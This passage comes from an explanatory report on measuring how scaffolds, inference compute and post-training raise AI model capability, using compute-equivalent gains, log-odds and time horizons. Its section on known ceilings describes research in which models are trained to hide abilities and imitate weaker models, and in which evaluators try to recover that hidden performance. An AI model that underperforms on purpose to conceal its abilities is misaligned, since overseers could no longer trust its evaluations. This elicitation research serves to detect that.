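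| *Coding Agents Have Converged* | 20 pairs from 7 models and 10 scaffolds | Range of 47.9 points | Range of 37.6 points |
| Claw-SWE-Bench, in *Doc2Harness* | Software engineering tasks | Shift of 29.4 points | Shift of 27.4 points |

The rows disagree partly because they use different measures and partly because each result depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. Scaffolds look more important when the models tested are similar, and less important when the scaffolds are similar. For example, Wang and colleagues found that scores on the patient-history tasks varied 0.64 times as much between scaffolds as between models. When they left out two of the five models but kept the same scaffolds, the figure rose to 1.45.

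The leaderboard figures call for extra caution. *Coding Agents Have Converged* describes its ranges as associations in sparse data, since a team that builds a scaffold may also tune it more carefully for a particular model. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results with nine scaffolds ranged from 168 to 317 of the 500 tasks solved. When the same team later resubmitted the same model and scaffold, the result typically changed by about 27 tasks.

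These results don't settle the wider argument about what limits agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) calls the scaffold "the binding constraint" on long tasks, at least where leaderboards guide research and product decisions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that newer models generally scored higher than older ones on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and concludes that agents still need an underlying model with strong planning and coding skills. The crossed experiments suggest that neither factor dominates everywhere. But they compare models from different developers and mostly don't relate scores to training compute, so they can't be used to calculate a CEG for a scaffold.

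### Scaffolds that help only some models

A scaffold can help one model a great deal and another not at all, and an average can hide this. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B completed 26% of the browser tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code, none in OpenAI's own Codex, and at most 3% in the other three scaffolds. Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model, completed between 32% and 47% in each of the five scaffolds.

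Much of the difference between scaffolds came from how many questions the model answered rather than the quality of its answers. On the calculations and the patient histories, Wang and colleagues compared scores on the questions that a model had answered in every scaffold. For most models, these scores differed by only 2 to 6 points between scaffolds. The share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points, because some scaffolds failed to get an answer out of the model before the run ended.

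Wang and colleagues then built their own scaffold and switched off one feature at a time. One feature kept a written plan in front of the model at every step. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B's success on the browser tasks fell from 18% to about zero, and its typical run became much shorter. Qwen's success rate did not change. On these tasks, a CEG for the planning feature would be 1 for Qwen and above 1 for GPT-OSS-120B, provided that GPT-OSS-120B's scaling curve rises.

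Model size doesn't explain that contrast in any simple way, though other enhancements do seem to need a minimum size. Toolformer's tools are one example. Another is including solved problems in the prompt, which helped small versions of GPT-3 only a little. The CEG is about 1 below the minimum size and may be large above it. Giving both models the same tools doesn't remove this problem, because the result still depends on whether the smaller model reaches that size.

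Tools also add little when the model lacks the underlying skill. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents could generally find a password in a set of files, but none managed the harder tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. In the 2026 medical tests, none of the three models in the main results completed more than 10% of the clinical data workflows in any of the five scaffolds.

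A scaffold that produces no gain on a small model may still help a larger one. Evaluators therefore have to measure its CEG again when the model changes, with the tools that the new model's users are likely to have.

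## Do gains carry over to other tasks and multiply when combined?

A CEG can vary as much between tasks as between models. Extra training tends to help with many tasks, while enhancements range from general to very narrow. Davidson and colleagues consider chain-of-thought prompting, majority voting and agent scaffolds fairly general, because reasoning, planning and correcting errors are useful in many fields. But a verifier trained on mathematical solutions helps only with mathematics.

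A better-trained model doesn't improve at every task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. This is only indirect evidence about compute, because newer models differ from older ones in more than training compute.

### InstructGPT and RETRO

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples of people following instructions. People then compared answers from the model, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answers they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the second model rated highly. These steps together took about 0.3% of the compute used to train GPT-3 originally.

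As mentioned earlier, the CEG was over 3,900 on instruction following, but there was no gain on many standard language tests. The CEG was over 130 on three other tests: TruthfulQA, summaries of news articles and summaries of online posts. On these, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat a GPT-3 with 175 billion. (TruthfulQA has the flat scaling curve described earlier, so its figure means little.)

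Davidson and colleagues got the figure of 3,900 by multiplying 30 by 130. Fine-tuning on the examples improved people's ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning then raised them further, by more than a 130-fold increase did. The largest GPT-3 in the comparison was only about 130 times the size of the smallest, so the figure of 3,900 depends on the assumption that the two gains multiply.

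RETRO, a technique from DeepMind, lets a model search a large text database for passages similar to the one it is working on and use them to help predict the next word. Adding RETRO to an already trained model took less than 3.3% of the original training compute and increased the compute needed to run the model by less than 10%.

On Wikitext103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, even the smallest model with the database (172 million parameters) beat the largest without it (7.5 billion), so the CEG was at least 43. On C4, a collection of web pages, it was 8 or 17 depending on the models compared, and on Curation Corpus and LAMBADA it was close to 1. A database helps most when it already contains something close to the answer, and Lifland and colleagues point out that the 43 comes from text that closely resembles passages in the training corpus.

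Lifland and colleagues assigned each technique a single gain for an "average task", giving InstructGPT 30 and RETRO 2. These numbers are of little use for assessing a particular danger, because the gain on the relevant task could be near the top of the range or near 1. An enhancement's narrowness is not much reassurance either, because developers can often rebuild it for another field. For instance, Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone could train a verifier on instructions for biological experiments.

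### When gains multiply

Suppose one enhancement adds d₁ points to a score, another adds d₂, and a tenfold increase in training compute adds b. If the model keeps all the points from both, the combined CEG is

10^((d₁ + d₂)/b) = 10^(d₁/b) × 10^(d₂/b)

The compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) of two enhancements multiply if the benchmark points they add can be summed. The combined CEG is less than the product when both enhancements correct the same mistakes. For example, if chain-of-thought prompting and a calculator each correct the same 20 arithmetic problems out of 100, a model with both does no better than a model with one.

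Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns usually diminish when enhancements are combined, because multiplying their gains in full gives absurd totals. If ten enhancements were each equivalent to five times the training compute, together they would be equivalent to nearly 10 million times. But they found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and in combination.

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes programs for coding contests, provides a partial test. Its developers added six techniques, one at a time, to a version with about a billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2% overall, but three of the six steps lowered it. Each figure reflects all the techniques added so far, so a useless technique would look the same as one whose benefit an earlier technique had already provided.

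Lifland and colleagues wanted to forecast how far enhancements would improve a model after its release, so they needed a rule for combining them. They sorted techniques into the five kinds used by Davidson and colleagues and estimated a total CEG for each kind. They then ranked the totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and combined them with a constant M between 0 and 1:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

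The largest gain counts in full, and each further gain counts for less when M is below 1. For example, with three gains of 10 and M = 0.6, the exponents are 1, 0.6 and 0.36, so the combined gain is 10^1.96, or about 90. If M is 1, the gains multiply fully to 1,000, and if M is 0, only the largest counts.

The table applies the formula to those three gains and to Lifland and colleagues' totals for the five kinds of enhancement: 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The last column gives their estimates of how fast the combined CEG had been growing.

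| M | Three gains of 10 | All five kinds | Growth a year, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25 | 1,200 | 0.6 (4 times) |
| 0.45 | 45 | 5,700 | 0.8 (6 times) |
| 0.6 | 90 | 45,000 | 1.0 (10 times) |
| 0.8 | 275 | 2.4 million | 1.6 (40 times) |
| 1 | 1,000 | 860 million | not estimated |

Lifland and colleagues considered every value of M from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, but the total for the five kinds of enhancement varies about 2,000-fold across that range. They chose 0.6 by judgement after a few spot checks. Lower values seemed plausible because some combinations would cost too much to run, and because researchers publish gains on the tests where a technique works best. The inputs are also unreliable. The total for data enhancements rises from 30 to 134 when one technique is included, even though they rated that technique as adding nothing to the others. Without that increase,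 the total for all five kinds at M = 0.6 falls from 45,000 to about 19,000.

They warned readers not to take the growth rate too seriously, partly because newer enhancements tend to use more inference compute than older ones. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from using more compute.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence for a higher M was a pair of scaffolds, LATS and ReAct. On HotpotQA, ReAct alone gave a gain equivalent to about 4 times the compute. Multiplying that by the 400 for LATS gives 1,600, slightly less than the 1,850 they estimated for the two together. This surprised them because they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. In points, though, ReAct added 9, LATS 39 and the two together 49, one more than the sum. The result is good evidence that neither scaffold reduced the other's gain on this test, but a single extra point is no evidence that they strengthened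 each other.

### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Inference compute is the easiest enhancement to compare with training compute. Both consist of arithmetic operations, and an evaluator can increase either one gradually. If a tenfold increase in inference compute adds 6 points to a score and a tenfold increase in training compute adds 12, two tenfold increases in inference compute can replace one in training compute. This ratio is stable only as long as each further tenfold increase in either kind of compute adds the same number of points as the last.

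AlphaCode, an early example, generated many candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted ten of the rest. A version with about 300 million parameters that generated a million candidates per problem beat a 9-billion-parameter version that generated 1,000 per problem. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train, so generating 1,000 times as many candidates had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of over 100.

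How much extra inference compute the small model used depends on the comparison. It used 1,000 times as much as it would have with 1,000 candidates, but only about 33 times as much as the large model, because each of its candidates took about a thirtieth as much compute as one from the large model.

More recent estimates fall in a similar range. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped published scores by training compute and by the number of tokens that models used. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, one group needed about 111,000 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The post reports this increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two figures give a ratio of about 14, or 1.2 orders. An earlier analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, which the post cites in support, estimated that saving one order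 of magnitude in training compute requires one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

Tokens are an imperfect measure of compute because a smaller model needs fewer operations per token. If developers had trained both groups by the standard recipe, a tenfold cut in training compute would make a model about a third the size. Generating 14 times the tokens would then require only four or five times the computation. The groups also mix models from different developers and dates, so better algorithms could explain some of the difference.

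Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger used nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each gained from extra reasoning. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token, but on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller one gained more. The larger model tended to have the advantage on the harder benchmarks. These results suggest that a small model gets the least from extra tokens on hard tasks, where it most needs to catch up. The post concludes the opposite, that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks.

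The trade-off between training and inference also has limits in both directions. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, after which extra inference could not make up for less training. Villalobos and Atkinson also found diminishing returns to training when inference stayed fixed.

The inference budget also affects which baseline model to use. The CEG assumes that developers trained every model as efficiently as possible, but the most efficient way to train a model depends on how people will run it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) compares models at equal inference budgets, so smaller ones get more attempts at each problem. It finds that the best use of training compute is then to train a smaller model on more text than the standard recipe recommends. An evaluator who used the standard recipe for the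 baseline would be comparing the enhanced model with one that is inefficient for repeated attempts.

### Why an automatic check matters

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. That success is useful only if someone or something can recognise it. Picking one of the 100 answers at random leaves the chance at 1%, and majority voting fails unless the right answer is the most common one.

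The gain from generating many attempts at a problem depends on how well a correct one can be identified. In results that Lifland and colleagues collected for an OpenAI programming model on HumanEval, the model solved 47% of the problems in one attempt and produced at least one correct program for 92% of them in 100 attempts. CodeT, a technique in which the model writes its own tests and uses them to pick a program, reached 66%. On the S-curve that Lifland and colleagues fitted to HumanEval, 100 attempts with a perfect check are equivalent to about 160 times the training compute. With the model's own tests they are equivalent to about 4 or 5 times, and with no check they give no gain.

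*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model in which a judge picks the best of several answers. Generating more answers helps more than adding training data if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested the effect of feedback on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they learned whether each answer was right. In the other half they learned only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no significant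 effect on success on the other three benchmarks.

The scoring helped even the runs without feedback, because the researchers counted a problem as solved if any submission was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### How the gain depends on the budget

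McFadyen and colleagues also measured what happens when an evaluator raises the token budget well above its usual level. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual and extended budgets, in tokens | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
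| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Gains on TerminalBench seem small, but its budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench scores barely changed with over 600 times the usual budget, so even that much extra inference can't replace training on that test. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

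A statement such as "this technique has a CEG of 10" is incomplete without the inference budget. LATS, for example, used about 80 times as much inference compute as plain prompting. Readers need to know whether the baseline model had the same budget, since extra attempts might have closed much of the gap. The budget also determines who can afford to use the technique, and how often.

How a model spends the budget matters too. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones at the same total cost. Splitting the budget worked best on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model only has to answer a question. It worked worst on tasks where the model has to change files or programs step by step, because each new attempt starts over.

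### Official cyber evaluations

Cyberattacks have an automatic check, since an attacker can usually see whether an intrusion worked. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments in which AISI and Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual, with AISI raising its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the score, and the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, so when a test uses a small budget, that reflects the evaluator's habits more than what an attacker could afford.

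Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens than newer ones did. AISI cautioned that it could not separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, that its samples were small, and that the pattern might not extend beyond cyber tasks.

AISI later measured the effect by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the number of tokens from 2.5 million to 50 million raised that length from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because when AISI described the suite in May, its longest task took 12 hours. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

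These evaluations measure how much extra inference helps, but not how much training compute would give the same gain, because AISI doesn't report the models' training compute. They also suggest that the exchange rate between inference and training compute changes over time. If newer models gain more from each extra token, a rate measured on last year's models will understate how much extra inference helps this year's.

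### Where the exchange rate is stable

Inference compute can replace training compute most dependably on short tasks that can be checked automatically, such as programming problems with good tests or mathematics problems with a known answer. The smaller model must already succeed occasionally, the inference budget must be below the point where that model's scores level off, and both models should come from the same family. Even under roughly these conditions, published estimates of the increase in inference compute needed to replace a tenfold increase in training compute range from about 10 to 100 times. An evaluator can conclude from these estimates that a small inference budget may hide a large gain, but they are too imprecise for setting a limit on training compute.

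Short cyber challenges probably come close to meeting the conditions, although nobody has published both slopes for them. Long network attacks meet the conditions less well, because a smaller model may never get past a difficult step and a mistake can alert the defenders. Laboratory work meets them even less well. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may wait days to learn whether a step worked and has to pay for materials each time, so they can't make a thousand attempts.

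## Is it better to report the change in test score itself?

An evaluator can avoid exchange rates by reporting the change in a test score without converting it. If a model solves 30% of a set of tasks without a scaffold and 45% with it, the raw score uplift is 15 percentage points. After building a forecast on compute-equivalent gains (CEGs), Lifland and colleagues tentatively recommended that future work concentrate on trends in raw performance, especially over long periods, though they still saw some value in the CEG for small changes.

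A very high compute-equivalent gain (CEG) may mainly reflect a flat scaling curve. The CEG also becomes harder to define over longer periods, because it compares the enhanced model with an increasingly large hypothetical one.

Raw scores also suited Lifland and colleagues' question of how dangerous an open or stolen model might become as people invent new enhancements. An evaluator can study this by keeping one model fixed, adding each year's enhancements and plotting its scores. A second line, for each year's newest model with the newest enhancements, would show how the old model's gains compare with progress at the frontier. Lifland and colleagues thought such experiments would be simple in principle, since the code for many enhancements is free online.

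### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR ran a small experiment of this kind in March 2024. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs, science questions and rough numerical estimates. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by that limit.

In a basic scaffold, the GPT-4 base model, which was trained only to predict text, completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, which was trained further to follow instructions and use tools, completed 30% in the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also had the model generate eight possible actions at each step and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick one. These changes raised the score to 38%.

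METR could not rule out chance as the cause of the last 8 points. The 95% margins on the scores of 30% and 38% were about 6 points each. If the two scores were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from just below zero to about 16 points. The result is therefore compatible with no gain, but also with a gain more than half as large as OpenAI's.

METR compared the gain from OpenAI's post-training, which it put at 26 points before rounding the scores, with the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. With both models in METR's best scaffold, GPT-4 led by a similar amount, so the post-training was worth about one step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 on these tasks. This comparison uses two real models and doesn't require knowing how much compute either one took. But it is coarse, and it means little to readers who never used those models.

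METR listed several reasons why its estimates could be too high:

- It had chosen tasks of about the right difficulty for its agents, and kept some groups of tasks only if a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve at least one. This probably exaggerated the differences between agents.
- It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the starting score of 5% was probably too low.

It also gave reasons why they could be too low:

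- Few of the tasks were dangerous. Cybersecurity and AI research together made up only 3% of the total weight, and OpenAI might have left more room for improvement there than on ordinary tasks.
- METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's service, and it did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.
- METR had developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4. With equal effort, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have scored higher, which would have made the step between the models smaller and OpenAI's gain worth more than one step.

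METR tentatively concluded that an agent is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it competently, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement. Making an agent worse was easy, since two popular open-source scaffolds scored noticeably lower than METR's basic one with the same model.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A more recent case shows how much a scaffold can still change a fully trained model's score. The ARC Prize foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, or scaffold, and 99.9% with a second one called the Provider Adapter.

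With the standard harness, the model has to select which notes to carry from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter instead uses OpenAI's features for managing context, which keep the model's private reasoning between turns and condense long conversations to fit in its context window.

Because the model and the games were the same, the 37-point difference is good evidence that context management matters a great deal on this test. An evaluator who had seen only the standard result would have underestimated what Astra could do with features that any paying developer can use. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

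But the 37 points come from comparing the best run with each harness, and those runs used different settings for how hard the model reasons. ARC Prize also published the scores at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
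| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The same change of harness raises scores by 36 to 81 points. Scores with the Provider Adapter are all close to 100%, so the uplift depends almost entirely on the model's score without it.

The 37 points also don't show which feature helped, or how much another model would gain. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points, from 13.3% to 38.3%. But OpenAI measured that gain on the benchmark's public games, which are easier than the private ones used for Astra, and gave no separate score for each feature.

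A gain on one game also doesn't predict a gain on another. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a hand-built harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The average gain over the two games would be about 49 points, which is far from the gain on either one.

Readers can also mistake a gain from the harness for a gain from the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was scored with the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. The two models differ by 55 points when they use the same harness, and the other 37 points of the 92-point difference come from changing Astra's harness.

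François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts results from different settings if developers clearly report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He excludes harnesses built specifically for the benchmark. This rule is sensible for measuring general ability, but a safety evaluator might want to include such harnesses, since an attacker could build one for a particular task.

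### Unequal points, ceilings and harm

A point can represent very different amounts of improvement, even within one test. To score a model on a level, *ARC-AGI-3* divides the number of actions people typically need by the number the model took, then squares the result. (It also gives later levels more weight and caps the credit for beating people.) A model that takes four times as many actions as people scores 6%, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes the same number scores 100%. Halving the number of actions therefore adds 19 points the first time and 75 the second.

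Astra's 62.7% is also not the share of games it solved. A model would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than people, or if it matched people on the early levels and never finished the last ones. In a five-level game, for instance, completing the first four levels as efficiently as people earns 67%. Someone judging whether a model can finish a long task would need to know which of these happened.

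When a test has a maximum score, changes in score understate gains near the top of the scale. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed on average 52% fewer actions per level than people and scored 98.6%. A model that exactly matched people on every level would have scored 100%, so further gains in efficiency would barely raise Astra's score.

The same problem affects tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and so reached the test's limit. The programmer Simon Willison lists Astra's score on ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, as 42.4%, up from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An enhancement that made Astra better at exploiting software flaws could still raise its score on ExploitGym, but not on ExploitBench.

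Even the uplift on ExploitBench is unclear, because published scores for the older model, Sol, differ. Willison gives Sol's score as 78.5%, which makes Astra's gain 21.5 points. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch page first gave Sol 5.5% and later 11.5%, which would make the gain about 90 points. Different settings or scoring may explain the discrepancy, but a reader who sees only the uplift would not know about it.

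Finally, a score has no fixed relation to harm. Suppose two enhancements each raise a model's score by 10 points by letting it solve ten more of 100 cyber tasks. The first adds routine tasks that any hobbyist could do with public tools, and the second adds tasks that previously required an expert. Only the second lets many more people carry out a serious attack. An evaluator can partly address this by publishing the newly solved tasks alongside the uplift, but someone still has to judge what those tasks make possible.

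### What log-odds can repair

A standard statistical transformation corrects some of the unevenness within a test. If a model completes a share p of the tasks, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

Here are two gains of 10 points each:

| Score | Failure rate | Odds of success | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 50% to 40% | 1 to 1.5 | 0.41 |
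| 89% to 99% | 11% to 1% | 8.1 to 99 | 2.50 |

The first enhancement eliminates a fifth of the failures, and the second eliminates ten elevenths. Measured in log-odds, the second gain is about six times as large.

Scores often level off near the top. If they follow an S-curve like the one Lifland and colleagues fitted to HumanEval, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting score. On their curve that amount is about 1.16, so going from 50% to 60% takes about 2.2 times the compute, and from 89% to 99% about 140 times.

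An evaluator who doesn't know the slope can still compare enhancements on the same test. If one enhancement adds twice the log-odds of another, it is equivalent to twice as many tenfold increases in compute, provided the S-curve is logistic. In METR's experiment, OpenAI's post-training added about three times as many points as METR's own improvements, but about six times the log-odds.

Log-odds don't make different tests comparable, because compute raises scores faster on some tests than on others. Comparing tests requires a joint scale such as the one by Ho and colleagues. Log-odds also don't remove ceilings. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, and the log-odds of scores near 100% depend on very few wrong answers. If a model goes from 89 to 99 correct answers on a 100-question test, its log-odds rise by 2.5. With one more wrong answer, they would have risen by only 1.8.

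The formula is also meant for shares of tasks completed, so it does not suit ARC-AGI-3's squared efficiency scores. If an evaluator applied it anyway, the gain from Astra's change of harness would be 3.7 or 6.4, depending on whether they used the Provider Adapter run that scored 98.6% or the one that scored 99.9%.

### Tests in which the ceiling is known

A gain in points or log-odds shows how far an enhancement raised a score, but not how much ability the test still missed. To find out, researchers have deliberately hidden abilities in models and then checked how much of them evaluators could recover. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password provides a ceiling, so an evaluator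 can express an uplift as a share of the hidden gap:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

Suppose a locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it. If an evaluator works on the model without the password and raises its score to 56%, the evaluator has recovered 90% of the gap.

In most of these experiments, fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered nearly all of the hidden performance. For tasks with long written answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains little information. The exception was explaining mistakes in code, where the model stayed well below its ceiling even with many demonstrations.

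The demonstrations' quality mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the ceiling, even with many demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of real evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability but worked much worse on mathematics, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to learn from.

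Prompting, the easiest kind of elicitation, did worse in a later experiment. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found it very unreliable for recovering hidden abilities. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the same task recovered all of the hidden performance, and sometimes more. On one set of cyber challenges, the password raised a locked model's score by 13 points, while training on the demonstration raised it by about 35, so the score with the password is not always the model's limit. Models with nothing hidden sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points on a science test, which means their original scores had also understated their ability.

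Researchers have since matched fine-tuning without changing the model's weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's internal activity when locked and unlocked, then set a few of the locked model's internal values to match the unlocked state. On eleven locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions. They used the password to record the unlocked state, but a real evaluator would have to find examples of full performance in some other way. The method also failed on a lock that disrupts the model's internal activity each time it runs.

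These results are encouraging for evaluators who can fine-tune a model and have good demonstrations, but abilities that researchers hide on purpose may be easier to recover than those that an ordinary test misses. In a small-scale experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. For the most dangerous tasks, there may be no human or model good enough to provide the demonstrations. The password reveals only what a model can do by itself, so an evaluator who recovers 100% of the hidden gap still has to measure what a browser, a debugger or a better scaffold would add.

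## Can gains be measured by the length of task a model completes?

A ten-point gain doesn't show how hard the newly solved tasks were. One way to measure difficulty is to time how long people take on each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

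### From timed tasks to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, which takes people about three seconds, the model picks out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest asks for code that makes a trading simulator 30 times faster, and takes about eight hours. They estimated each model's horizon in four steps:

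1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, t. Where no human times exist, researchers estimate the length.
2. The model, inside a scaffold, attempts each task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. A computer fits an S-curve to the results, in which success becomes less likely as the logarithm of t rises.
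4. The horizon, h, is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has a simple form when written as odds:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1, the curve predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a slope of 0.5, the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

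A model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the 90-minute to 3-hour tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A scaffold that only let the model retry would help on the tasks with mixed results but not on those it always failed.

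### From a ratio of horizons to months of progress

If an enhancement raises a model's horizon from 2 hours to 4, the gain is a ratio of 2. If the slope stays at 1, this doubles the odds of success at every task length, so the success rate rises from 80% to 89% on half-hour tasks and from 20% to 33% on eight-hour tasks.

The ratio between two horizons is more trustworthy than either horizon alone. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a task's measured length depends heavily on who does it. But if the slower group took ten times as long on every task, using their times would make both horizons ten times longer and leave the ratio unchanged.

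METR's trend lines allow a further conversion, into calendar time:

months of progress = log₂(new horizon/old horizon) × doubling time in months

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger suite of 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. AISI fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons from late 2024 onward and got a doubling time of 4.2 months.

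| Trend used | Doubling time | Gain from 2 to 4 hours | Gain from 2 to 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 3 months | 9 months |
| AISI's fit to METR's data, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 4 months | 13 months |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 4 months | 13 months |
| Kwa and colleagues, since 2019 | 207 days | 7 months | 20 months |

The doubling time used to convert task length into months is uncertain, but an error in it changes the number of months only in proportion. An error in the scaling slope does more damage to the compute estimate because it acts through an exponent. The highest figure in each of the last two columns is little more than twice the lowest.

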